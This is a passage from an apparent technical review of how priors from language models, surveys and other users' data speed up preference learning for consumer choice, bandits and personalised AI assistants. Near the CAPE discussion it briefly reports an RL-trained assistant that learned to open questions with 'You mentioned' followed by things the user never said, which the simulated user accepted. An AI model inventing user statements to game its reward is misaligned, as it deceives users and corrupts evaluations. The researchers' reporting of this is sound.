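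*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with only 35%. But they had trained it on people, so this does not show how well it would predict artificial players after training on them. The lack of a mechanism is a practical problem for value learning. BEAST has separate terms for a gamble's estimated value, for biased simulation and for noise, so a designer could try to keep the first and discard the others. Centaur predicts the choice as a whole, without indicating which part reflects what the person wanted.

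## Consumer choices with a language model's guess as the prior

Unlike Centaur, an older line of research puts the prior on what people want and uses it to work out the best choice. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) did this for women considering a prenatal test. Testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome raises the risk of miscarriage, so the right decision depends on how a woman feels about each possible outcome. Clinicians often ignored differences in women's preferences and recommended testing to every woman over 35.

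The standard way to measure such feelings is to offer gambles. The interviewer describes a health condition and a pill that either cures it or causes a painless death, and asks whether the person would take the pill. The interviewer then varies the odds until the answer changes, and moves on to the next outcome. The prenatal decision had 108 outcomes, far too many for such an interview.

Chajewska and colleagues started from the answers of 51 pregnant women in an earlier study. They fitted a bell curve to the women's utilities for each outcome, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For a new woman, their program finds the best course of action under its current distribution over her utilities and estimates how much utility she would lose, on average, if it stopped there. If the loss is small enough, it stops. Otherwise it asks her the question whose answer should improve the decision most,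 updates the distribution and repeats.

The program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser limit on the loss, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter limit. A few women needed 16. The average loss was at most 0.04 with the looser limit and 0.015 with the stricter one. Chajewska and colleagues did not run the program with an uninformative prior, so we don't know how much of the reduction in questions came from the 51 women's data and how much from the choice of questions.

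The width of the prior mattered as well as its centre, because the program used the width to decide when to end the interview. If the prior had been too narrow, the program would have stopped too early. In the tests, the predicted loss was usually larger than the actual loss, so the program tended to ask too many questions.

### The usual prior in choice research

Marketing and transport researchers mostly learn from choices between products or trips. Their basic tool is the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Person i attaches a weight to each attribute, such as price or travel time. If β_i is the list of weights and x_j the list of attributes of option j, then

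P(person i chooses j) = exp(x_j · β_i) / Σ_l exp(x_l · β_i)

The sum runs over all the options on offer.

A survey might need to estimate a dozen weights for each person from only ten choices. The usual solution is a hierarchical Bayesian model, the kind Kim and colleagues fitted to moral judgments. The estimate for a new customer starts from the average weights of the people surveyed, adjusted for age or income if the survey recorded them. The spreads and correlations of the weights across people determine how far one choice should move the estimates.

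Building this prior requires data on how similar people chose between similar products. A company with a new product has no such data and may have to start from an uninformative prior centred on zero.

### Asking a language model for trade-offs

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people buy and why, so researchers have tried using them in place of a survey. Handa and colleagues introduced an early system, OPEN, in 2024. As Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GUIDE*, a language model proposes the features that matter in a domain, and a Bayesian learner picks the pairwise comparisons that should reveal most about the user's weights on those features. Tiwari and colleagues object that the language model may invent features that do not predict real decisions. Their own system derives its features and prior from survey data on investors.

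Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model to set the centre of the prior. Weights in a logit model have no natural unit, so a question such as "how much does this person dislike travel time, as a number?" has no sensible answer. A question about money does. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the choice to the language model, along with anything known about the user.
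2. Ask it for trade-offs, such as how much the user would pay to save an hour.
3. Convert the trade-offs into weights, and put a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each weight.
4. Update the bell curves by Bayes' rule as the user makes choices.

One data set comes from a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train in Switzerland. Travellers chose between Swissmetro, an ordinary train and, if they owned one, a car. A typical profile describes a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes second class and earns between 50,000 and 100,000 francs a year. The language model estimates what an hour is worth to her in francs, and how much extra she would pay for the train or the car if all three took the same time and cost the same.

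Suppose the answer for an hour is 30 francs, or half a franc per minute. A minute should then lower her utility half as much as a franc does. To make weights comparable across attributes, Arcanjo and colleagues measure each attribute in standard deviations, taken over all the options in the survey. They also fix the centre for price at −1. The centre for time is then

β_time = −(value of an hour / 60) × (standard deviation of time / standard deviation of price)

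If travel times had a standard deviation of 60 minutes and prices one of 50 francs, the weight on time would be −0.5 × 60/50 = −0.6. An option that is an hour faster and 30 francs more expensive gains 0.6 for time and loses 0.6 for price, so the traveller is indifferent, as she should be if she values an hour at 30 francs. If the faster option costs only 10 francs more, its score is 0.4 higher, and the formula gives it a 60% chance of being chosen.

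The prior around these numbers is wide. With a centre of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, it gives a 27% chance that the weight on time is positive, meaning that the traveller enjoys longer journeys. Hardly anyone would consider that plausible, but a prior this wide lets a few choices move the estimate a long way.

The language model determines only the ratios between weights. The researchers make their own assumption about how consistently people choose. They fix the price weight at −1, which means that when two options differ only in price, by one standard deviation, 73% of people take the cheaper one. The fixed weight plays the same role as the number c in the softmax for robot demonstrations.

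### Seven data sets

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from each of seven public data sets, using Qwen3-32B, a language model small enough to run cheaply. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly before the learner had seen any of the person's choices. The last two columns give the data worth of the language model's prior, measured as the number of people a company would have to survey before hierarchical Bayes did better than the prior.

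| Data set | Uninformative prior | Agentic-Priors | Hierarchical Bayes, whole survey | Worth in people, by accuracy | Worth in people, by log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 6 | 10 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 61.9 | 78.3 | under 6 | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 | under 2 | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5 | 53.5 | 66.0 | under 3 | 18 |
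| Beer | 35.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 65 | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 4 | 12 |

The language model's prior raised accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains are partly due to a poor baseline, because the uninformative prior did worse than chance on Swissmetro (35%) and on the London trips (25%). Suppose three trips cost 10, 20 and 90 francs, and the learner considers it equally likely that people like or dislike high prices. The 90-franc trip gets nearly all the probability if people like high prices, while the other two trips share it if people dislike them. Averaged over both cases, the 90-franc trip has the highest probability, so the learner predicts it even though few people would take it. Measured against chance, the gains on these two data sets are about 28 and 37 points.

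Some of the remaining gain may not come from the language model's knowledge. The prompt for Swissmetro mentions that time and cost reduce utility, and the researchers set the price weight themselves. They did not test a prior with only these assumptions, which would have been a stricter baseline. All seven data sets are public, and a language model could have learned published estimates from them in training, which would not help with a new product. However, the researchers tried no language model larger than 32 billion parameters, so a more capable one might do better.

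The language model mostly contributed knowledge of the typical customer, and adding personal details helped less than one might expect. Personal details raised accuracy by 15 points on the London trips, where the profile included whether the person had a driving licence and a car, and by 7 or 8 points on Swissmetro and beer. They made no clear difference on the three car data sets and lowered accuracy by 3 points on credit cards.

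Each person in these surveys made between 6 and 17 choices. By log-loss, the language model's prior was therefore worth roughly 90 to 300 choices by other people, but far fewer of the user's own. On the London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformative prior caught up in accuracy after one observed choice, though not in log-loss. One reason may be habit, since someone who drives on one trip will probably drive on the next. The language model's advantage shrank to between 1 and 3 points on the Chinese car data. On the other three data sets, 2 to 4 points remained after 6 to 12 choices.

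### A wrong centre and too much confidence

The two measures of a prior's worth differ because accuracy depends only on which option the prior ranks first, while log-loss also depends on how much probability it gives that option. Comparing the two measures can show what is wrong with a prior.

Arcanjo and colleagues also tested AutoElicit, a method that Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi published in 2025 for general prediction problems. It asks a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each weight 100 times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and merges the answers into one bell curve per weight. These are the log-losses before any observed choice, with AutoElicit's accuracy in the last column:

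| Data set | Uninformative prior | Agentic-Priors | AutoElicit | AutoElicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 1.092 | 0.853 | 0.821 | 69.3 |
| Trips in London | 1.405 | 1.128 | 1.583 | 22.9 |
| Cars, US | 1.101 | 0.989 | 1.220 | 48.9 |
| Cars, China | 1.100 | 1.150 | 1.313 | 46.0 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 0.697 | 0.689 | 1.276 | 41.1 |
| Beer | 1.098 | 1.048 | 1.314 | 27.3 |
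| Credit cards | 0.693 | 0.672 | 0.758 | 66.1 |

AutoElicit's log-loss was worse than the uninformative prior's on six of the seven data sets, but not always for the same reason. On credit cards, the centre of its prior was good and the only problem was overconfidence. AutoElicit picked the right offer 66% of the time. A forecaster who gave each of those picks a probability of 66% would have a log-loss of 0.640, better than anything in that row. AutoElicit's log-loss was 0.758, which the forecaster would get by giving each pick a probability of about 85%.

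With electric cars, AutoElicit was right 41% of the time, less often than a coin toss. The prior's centre was wrong, so lowering its confidence could at best reduce the log-loss to 0.693, the score for giving both cars even odds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoElicit, because Arcanjo and colleagues had to write a new prompt for choice problems. The method also does not elicit general preferences for one kind of option over another, so for beer it probably missed how often shoppers buy nothing.

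Agentic-Priors had a milder version of the credit-card problem on the Chinese car data. Accuracy was 7 points higher than with the uninformative prior, but log-loss was worse, at 1.150 against 1.100, though that difference is not statistically significant. Log-loss was 1.077 without the buyers' profiles, so the personal details may have led the language model to exaggerate. The prior still counts as worth 6 surveyed people because hierarchical Bayes is even more overconfident when fitted to fewer than 6. A prior that is worth some number of surveyed people therefore isn't guaranteed to beat an uninformative one.

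Exaggerated trade-offs can harm predictions much more. When Gemma-3-12B, an older language model, supplied the trade-offs for Swissmetro, it gave implausibly large sums of money. Accuracy was 57%, only 5 points lower than with Qwen3-32B, but log-loss rose to 1.95. This means the learner typically gave about a 14% chance to the option the traveller chose, while guessing evenly among the three options would have given it 33%.

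A prior can also be too confident in its own estimates, so that the user's choices hardly change them. Arcanjo and colleagues found this when they tried to get the width of the prior from the language model too. They asked it for a plausible range around each trade-off, and separately asked for the trade-offs eight times to see how much the answers varied. These are the results on Swissmetro:

| Width of the prior | Accuracy at start (%) | Log-loss at start | Accuracy after 6 choices (%) | Log-loss after 6 choices |
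|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ranges | 66.5 | 0.883 | 70.1 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times wider | 54.7 | 0.975 | 72.8 | 0.618 |
| Spread of eight answers | 70.1 | 0.821 | 72.1 | 0.765 |
| Fixed at 1 | 62.5 | 0.853 | 72.4 | 0.624 |

The narrow priors were the most accurate at the start, so a test without any observed choices would have favoured them. But their log-loss barely improved after six choices. The stated ranges had to be about 16 times wider before the learner improved as fast as it did with the fixed width. In the train example, the number of answers a prior counted as was inversely proportional to its variance, so a prior 16 times too narrow counts as 256 times too many answers. The eight repeated answers were no better a guide to the width, because they show how consistently the language model answers, not how much travellers differ.

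A final experiment swapped parts between the language model's prior and hierarchical Bayes. On credit cards, giving the language model's prior the spreads and correlations from the survey raised its starting accuracy only from 62.7% to 63.7%. After 11 choices, however, its accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 70.9% for the original prior and 77.9% for hierarchical Bayes. So the prior's centre determined how well the learner started, and the spreads and correlations determined how fast it recovered from a poor start. A survey of 25 people was enough to find a centre at least as good as the language model's on every data set, so a company that can survey 25 customers should probably do that instead of using the language model's guess.

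### Recommenders trained on invented answers

A language model can also supply a prior by answering in the customers' place. Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) did this in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* for contextual bandits, algorithms that show each visitor an option, observe the response and adjust. Language models played invented users and chose between pairs of options, and the bandit trained on these choices before it served its first real user. They measured regret, the reward lost by not always showing the best option. In a test with emails asking for charity donations, early regret fell by 14–17%, but GPT-4o simulated the donors. In a test with real survey answers, early regret fell by 19–20%.

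Some of the same researchers later tested how wrong the invented answers could be before they did harm. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, used a survey in which 1,970 Americans each made five choices between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. They flipped some of GPT-4o's answers at random and trained the bandit on the result. The table shows how much regret fell compared with a bandit that had no prior, with negative numbers meaning that it rose:

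| Share of answers flipped | 1,000 invented answers | 10,000 invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

The centre of the prior gets worse down the table, and the prior gets more confident from left to right. The bandit gives invented answers the same weight as real ones, so 10,000 of them count about as much as all 9,850 choices in the survey. The extra 9,000 answers reduced regret by another 4 points when none were flipped, but increased it by 24 points when 70% were flipped.

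At 50%, the invented answers are random, so the centre of the prior is close to indifference between all vaccines, as it is for a bandit without a prior. The main difference is that the trained bandit has a narrower prior and therefore explores less, which raised regret by 7.8%.

Bayley and colleagues also replaced answers with random ones and saw no clear harm, even when they replaced 70% of them. They conclude that bandits tolerate random errors better than flipped answers. But with two options, a random answer matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the answers amounts to flipping 35%. The answers also still helped when they were flipped at that rate.

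Their mathematical analysis combines the centre and the confidence in one number:

B² = (θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*)

θ₀ is the list of weights learned from the invented answers, and θ* is the list that describes real people. The matrix A₀ measures confidence and grows with the number of invented answers. If there were only one weight, B would be roughly proportional to the error in the centre times the square root of the number of answers. Ten times as many invented answers would then make the same error count about three times as much. The analysis gives a lower ceiling on regret when B is smaller than the corresponding number for a bandit without a prior. This is a useful guide, though a lower ceiling does not prove that the actual regret is lower.

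On each of three surveys, B correctly ranked four language models by how much they reduced regret, with a smaller B meaning a larger reduction. But calculating B requires consumers' real choices, which a company at a cold start doesn't have.

The other two surveys were about admitting immigrants and choosing holiday destinations. With 10,000 unflipped answers, no language model reduced regret by more than 4% on either. Qwen 3's unflipped answers raised regret by 1% to 3% on the holiday survey. The prior can also change when a company updates its language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo had reduced regret by more on all three surveys about nine months earlier.

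Designers can set the confidence of such a prior directly. Lee and Kang (2026) did so in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, which reports a live test at the online comics company Naver Webtoon. The site recommends comics by showing comments from other readers, and GPT-4.1 estimated how often people would click on each comment. The researchers gave each estimate the weight of 40 showings, so a comment with an estimate of 25% started with about 10 imaginary clicks and 30 imaginary misses. If 12 readers then saw it and none clicked, its estimated click rate would still be 20%, compared with 7% under a uniform prior.

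The median comment had only 12 showings a week, and the system discarded feedback older than seven days, so for most comments the language model's estimate always outweighed readers' feedback. Lee and Kang chose a prior weight of 40 to make the effect of the prior visible, not because it was the best value. The priors helped most where feedback was scarce, with the largest gains after a comment had received a little feedback rather than none.

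### When the language model does the choosing

In all these systems, a separate algorithm combines the prior with the feedback. In many AI agents, the language model does this itself by reading the results so far and picking the next action. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how well this works when the names of the options are misleading. The simplest task had three options that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points, so trying each option once is enough to find the best.

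The researchers measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. In a version about farming, the options had either meaningless names, such as "f4tjo5", or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.15 with meaningless names, the same as a standard bandit algorithm, and 0.03 with correct names. When the researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest", regret rose to 0.71 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for OLMo-3.1-32B. These models mostly kept choosing the option called "Highest", so they never learned that another one gave three times the reward.

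Swapping the names had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had a regret of 0.17. But in a harder task, recommending clothes to users with described tastes and climates, misleading product names raised its regret from 0.15 to 0.56. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so small differences mean little.

Warning the models that names could be misleading usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were accurate, but the size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks. Negative rewards had a more consistent effect. When the rewards were −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more and relied less on the names, although the differences between the options were unchanged. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models treat a negative number as a failure because they expect rewards to be positive.

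Some of this rigidity is unrelated to names. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had language models choose 100 times between two planets called X and Y, each with a 25% chance of gold. At the least random setting, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek each chose the same planet at least 80 times in at least 90% of runs. According to a statistical model fitted to their choices, they learned slowly from each result and almost always chose whichever planet looked slightly better. Making their output more random did not fix this.

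Arcanjo and colleagues compared the two ways of using a language model on real consumer choices. They gave Qwen3-32B each person's profile and earlier choices and had it predict the next ones directly. Direct prediction was never significantly better than using the same model for the prior and Bayes' rule for the updates. On four of the seven data sets, it fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. A designer can also widen the explicit prior when the language model seems overconfident. Direct prediction has no such setting, and the warnings that Austin and colleagues tried were an unreliable substitute.

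## New users of AI assistants and what other users' preferences reveal

An AI assistant can answer one question in many different ways, whereas a shopper picks from a few products that differ in a handful of attributes. If a physiotherapist and a patient both ask how to treat lower back pain, the physiotherapist may want anatomy and evidence while the patient wants plain instructions, but neither is likely to say so. At a cold start, when the assistant knows nothing about the user, it can ask questions, but few people will answer many before getting help. It therefore has to rely largely on what it has learned from other users.

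### Dozens of criteria and five questions

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, turned ten existing sets of test questions, on subjects from competition mathematics to social situations, into conversations with simulated users. Language models invented 100 personas and decided, for each persona and problem, which of 20 to 25 criteria mattered. Typical criteria are technical vocabulary, analogies and reassurance. Each criterion that matters has a level the user wants and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The score of an answer is

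alignment = Σ w_j × g_j

where g_j is a language model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how closely the answer matches the level the user wants on criterion j. The sum runs only over the criteria the user cares about.

The simulated user answers questions briefly and volunteers nothing, and the conversation can last at most five turns. Li and colleagues tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on each of the ten sets. In 61 of the 210 combinations, or 29%, the answers fitted the users worse when the model tried to learn their preferences than when it just answered. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and their answers tended to fit better when they asked more.

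Five questions would often not be enough either. If a user cares about 3 of 25 criteria, five questions about randomly chosen criteria will find 0.6 of the three on average and will miss all of them about half the time. The error rate for sparse preferences accounts for the questions needed to find out which criteria matter, and five will rarely be enough, so the remaining information has to come from a prior.

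### How one answer changes several predictions

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, learn this prior from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. Their method is called CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation). It represents a user by a hidden vector z and assumes that, once z is known, the preferences on different criteria are independent:

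P(profile | z) = product over criteria c of P(preference on c | z)

Anything that one preference reveals about another therefore goes through z. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the learner's beliefs about z:

P(z | all answers) ∝ P(latest answer | z) × P(z | earlier answers)

In the simplest case, z is just a type of user. Suppose 60% of users are casual and 40% are formal, and these are the shares of each type that want three things:

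| | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational tone | 80% | 10% |
| Formal definitions | 10% | 70% |
| Worked examples | 50% | 50% |

Before the assistant asks anything, the chance that a new user wants formal definitions is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 34%. The assistant then asks whether the user wants a conversational tone, and the user says no. Of all users, 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% are formal and would say no, and 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% are casual and would say no. The answer therefore raises the chance that this user is formal from 40% to 36/48 = 75%. The chance that the user wants formal definitions rises to 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 55%, although the assistant never asked about definitions.

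To choose a question, CAPE can calculate the information gain of each one, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about z:

gain = H(z) − expected H(z) after the answer

H is the entropy, which for two types runs from 0 bits, when the learner is certain of the type, to 1 bit, when both types are equally likely. It starts at 0.97 bits. A "no" to the question about conversational tone leaves 0.81 bits and a "yes" leaves 0.39. The average is 0.59, so the gain is 0.38 bits. Asking about worked examples has a gain of zero, because both types are equally likely to want them. The answer would reveal that preference but would not help predict any other.

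Bose and colleagues tried a model with user types, but a simpler model, in which z is just a record of the user's answers so far, did better in every domain. The simpler model uses a separate linear regression to predict the user's preference on each criterion. Each regression takes 28 numbers, two for each of 14 other criteria, which encode whether the user has answered a question about that criterion and what the answer was. With a constant, that makes 29 weights per criterion, or about 12,000 for the roughly 400 criteria in the study. As in hierarchical Bayes, the correlations between criteria are learned from other people's preferences.

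### What the 80.8% measures

The main test used four of the PrefDisco sets, with 100 problems each and 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE learned from 80% of the problems and was tested on the rest. Each problem had 20 to 30 criteria, and the model used the 15 most relevant. Each user cared about two to four criteria. After five questions, each method predicted the user's whole profile, and GPT-4.1 wrote an answer to fit the prediction. On the scale below, 0 is the score of an answer written without information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written from the true profile.

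| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask questions | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average profile for everybody | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

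The comparison with reinforcement learning that Bose and colleagues emphasise doesn't measure what the prior is worth, because the baseline is a different training method rather than the same learner with an uninformative prior. Their method reached 80.8% against 68.5% for reinforcement learning, and needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions for the same alignment. It used 12,000 parameters against 8 billion, though both methods also rely on GPT-4.1 to write the answer. The reinforcement learning model had to learn how preferences go together and which questions to ask, using only a single score at the end of each conversation. With 20 criteria there are nearly 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions, and the score does not show which question helped. In mathematics, the trained model ended up asking every user the same questions.

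The average profile is a more informative baseline. It beat reinforcement learning in three of the four domains without requiring any questions. The figure of "more than 15 times" comes from social reasoning and common sense, where the reinforcement learner did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. In those two domains, asking five questions with the reinforcement learner gave worse results than asking none, so the ratio of question counts reflects the reinforcement learner's weakness more than CAPE's strength.

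The closest like-for-like comparison is an ablation that removes the correlations from CAPE, so an answer about one criterion no longer changes the predictions for others. Without the correlations, CAPE stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. With them restored, it closed 21% of the gap between the average profile and the true one after five random questions, and 24% after five adaptive ones. Random questions reached 24% after six, so choosing questions adaptively saved about one question.

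On the scale from 0 to 100, the average profile accounts for about 75 points. The five answers, interpreted through the correlations, add about 5 more, of which less than 1 comes from choosing the questions. Random questions scored only 0.01 lower on the judge's five-point scale than the best rule in each domain, which is within the noise. Information gain was selected in only one of the four domains. Even the learner without correlations used the population average, so the study did not test an uninformative prior.

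Part of those 75 points may be due to the scoring, which ignores criteria the user doesn't care about and so doesn't penalize an answer for catering to every popular preference. The simulated population is another reason for caution. Language models wrote the profiles, so CAPE learned the correlations those models produce, and real people may be less consistent. When Li and colleagues checked the relevance of criteria against the majority view of three human annotators, accuracy was 61.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

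Simulated users can also hide a failure. In one variant of the reinforcement learning baseline, which used a more talkative simulated user, the assistant learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never mentioned, and the simulated user responded as if it had.

The prior also needs a lot of data. Eighty problems with 50 users each make 4,000 complete profiles per domain. Collecting these from people, at 15 questions per profile, would take 60,000 answers. For a small group, it would be easier to ask each person all 15 questions.

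### People who differ along a few dimensions

CAPE needs a written list of criteria, while personal reward models learn the relevant dimensions from comparisons of answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain why personal models are needed. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a single reward model for everyone that always picks the first gives 49% of people the answer they didn't prefer every time.

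Poddar and colleagues introduced an early method, variational preference learning (VPL), in 2024. One neural network, the encoder, converts a user's comparisons into a list of numbers, the user's code. A second network takes the code and a possible answer and predicts how much the user would like that answer. Adding random noise to the codes during training forces the second network to make sensible predictions for codes it has not seen, such as those of new users. VPL handles a new user by running their comparisons through the encoder, without retraining.

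In 2025, Bose and colleagues (with LoRe), Shenfeld and colleagues, and Barreto and colleagues independently proposed a simpler, low-rank design that models each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few reward functions shared by all users. Once training has fixed these functions, a new user's weights can be found by ordinary logistic regression, which is much easier to do reliably than training a network. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to the network's parameters, making each user's changes to them the product of a matrix shared by all users and a matrix specific to that user.

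Shenfeld and colleagues put all the users' choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. They then apply singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal component analysis, to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the table. These patterns give a first version of the functions, which further training refines. On simulated users with known traits, the main dimensions they recovered included two of those traits, informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate.

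Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and tested their model on 500 users who were not in the training data. The model learned 32 shared functions without being given the 13 features. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. As a control, they took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between users, and fitted its last layer to the same ten comparisons. This did not improve its predictions. The ordinary model's last layer has more weights to fit, which may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that the training data must identify who made each choice for a model to learn the dimensions along which people differ. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given the ten comparisons to read, did no better than chance.

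### How many comparisons a new user has to make

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with VPL and with a shared reward model that is the same for everybody. These are the percentages of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Data | Comparisons per new user | Shared model | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, people from 75 countries rating chatbots | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 |
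| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with similar tastes | 9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, paid annotators | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.7 |

On real people, the gain over the shared model ranges from 10 points with four comparisons to 2.4 points with fifty. The annotators in the last row were likely to differ less because they were all judging summaries, and there were only 20 of them to learn from. When each of those 20 supplied 100 comparisons instead of 150, the shared model fell to 60.0% and LoRe only to 66.2%. The structure therefore helped more when there was less data from other people.

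VPL did worse than the shared model for new users on PRISM, although it did slightly better for users it had trained on. A personal model with a poor prior can be worse for a newcomer than no personalisation. VPL also hardly improved as new users gave more comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on their simulated users, where VPL scored 78% after 5 answers and 80% after both 10 and 20, while their own method rose from 77% to 83% and then 85%. VPL's encoder worked as well as their weighted sum with few answers but improved less with more.

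In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, a separate model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Barreto and colleagues found that 30 comparisons were enough for their model to adapt well, and that more helped only slightly.

People can also describe what they want in words. Each PRISM participant had written instructions for an ideal chatbot. Answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary answers in 61.9% of cases, while answers chosen by the personal reward model of Shenfeld and colleagues beat them in 76.7% after five comparisons. A language model simulating the participants judged both, so the participants themselves might not have agreed.

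The same researchers also tested their method on 28 volunteers, who made 15 comparisons each. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's original in 67% of cases (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The personalised answer was always a revision of the original, and the study had no control in which answers were revised to suit the average user. Some of the 67% may therefore reflect a general preference for revised answers.

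The shared functions have to come from somebody's feedback too, and Barreto and colleagues analysed how best to collect it. With m people giving n comparisons each, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population is, for large m, at most roughly proportional to

√((W/n + V)/m)

W is how much the error varies between comparisons for the same person, and V is how much the average error varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the W term, so with a fixed number of people some error always remains. Suppose W and V are equal and there are 1,000 comparisons in total. Collecting ten from each of 100 people gives an error bound 2.3 times as high as collecting one from each of 1,000 people. In practice, though, one comparison per person is too few for a personal model, because it cannot show which preferences occur together.

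### People who do not fit the pattern

A prior based on other users can be wrong about someone in two ways. First, the person may combine common preferences in an uncommon way. In the example with casual and formal users, 22% of all users want neither a conversational tone nor formal definitions. Before the first question, the learner would correctly leave out definitions for these users. After they truthfully turn down the conversational tone, it estimates a 55% chance that they want definitions and wrongly includes them. The same update corrects the prediction for the 26% of users who want definitions but no conversational tone, so overall accuracy on this preference rises from 66% to 71%.

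Asking directly about definitions would correct the mistake. But the stronger the correlation, the more certain the learner is about the second preference and the less reason it has to ask. If the learner can ask only five questions, an unusual user may never get the chance to contradict the guess.

The weighted-sum models have less of this problem, because they fit each user's weights separately and any combination is possible in principle. Barreto and colleagues tested this by varying how much their simulated users agreed. At one extreme, all 8,192 combinations of likes and dislikes across the 13 features were equally common, so knowing one of a user's preferences didn't help predict the others. With at least 32 shared functions and enough training users, their model did almost as well there as on users who mostly agreed, while the shared reward model got much worse. LoRe is more restrictive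 because its weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. It can represent someone who dislikes what one function rewards only if another function rewards the opposite.

The second way is that the person cares about something that hardly anyone in the training data cared about. No setting of the weights can then express the preference, however many comparisons the person makes. This may have happened to some of the 28 volunteers. Some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, and Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of attributes may have missed what the second group wanted. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, so a broader group might have included more people whose preferences the attributes missed.

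Few of the experiments measure either risk directly. On PersonalLLM, LoRe beat the shared model by 7 points for very diverse users and 3 points for similar ones. But each of the very diverse users closely followed one of ten reward models, so with 1,000 training users, all ten tastes would have been well represented rather than rare. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (Lau, Choi and colleagues, 2024) included a simulated user whose preferences were a random mixture of three known groups. The paper's model, which learns from the history of the conversation, performed better for this user over 15 turns than a blend of three separately trained models did. But a mixture lies between the groups, where a model trained on them should do well.

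Barreto and colleagues ran a stricter test with reward models as simulated users, eight on one data set and ten on another. They trained their model on all but one of these users, then gave it 50 comparisons from the one left out. In most cases, it matched or beat the shared model. But each simulated user reflected the average opinion of many people, so the one left out was probably less unusual than a real person can be.

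The CAPE results cannot show whether inferred preferences harm less typical users, because Bose and colleagues removed criteria that fewer than three users held and did not report results by how typical a user was. The average of 80.8% could include a group whom the inferred preferences harmed. Bose and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on inferred preferences, and recommend that assistants tell users when they are personalising by inference and let them correct the guess.

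## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as comparisons increase

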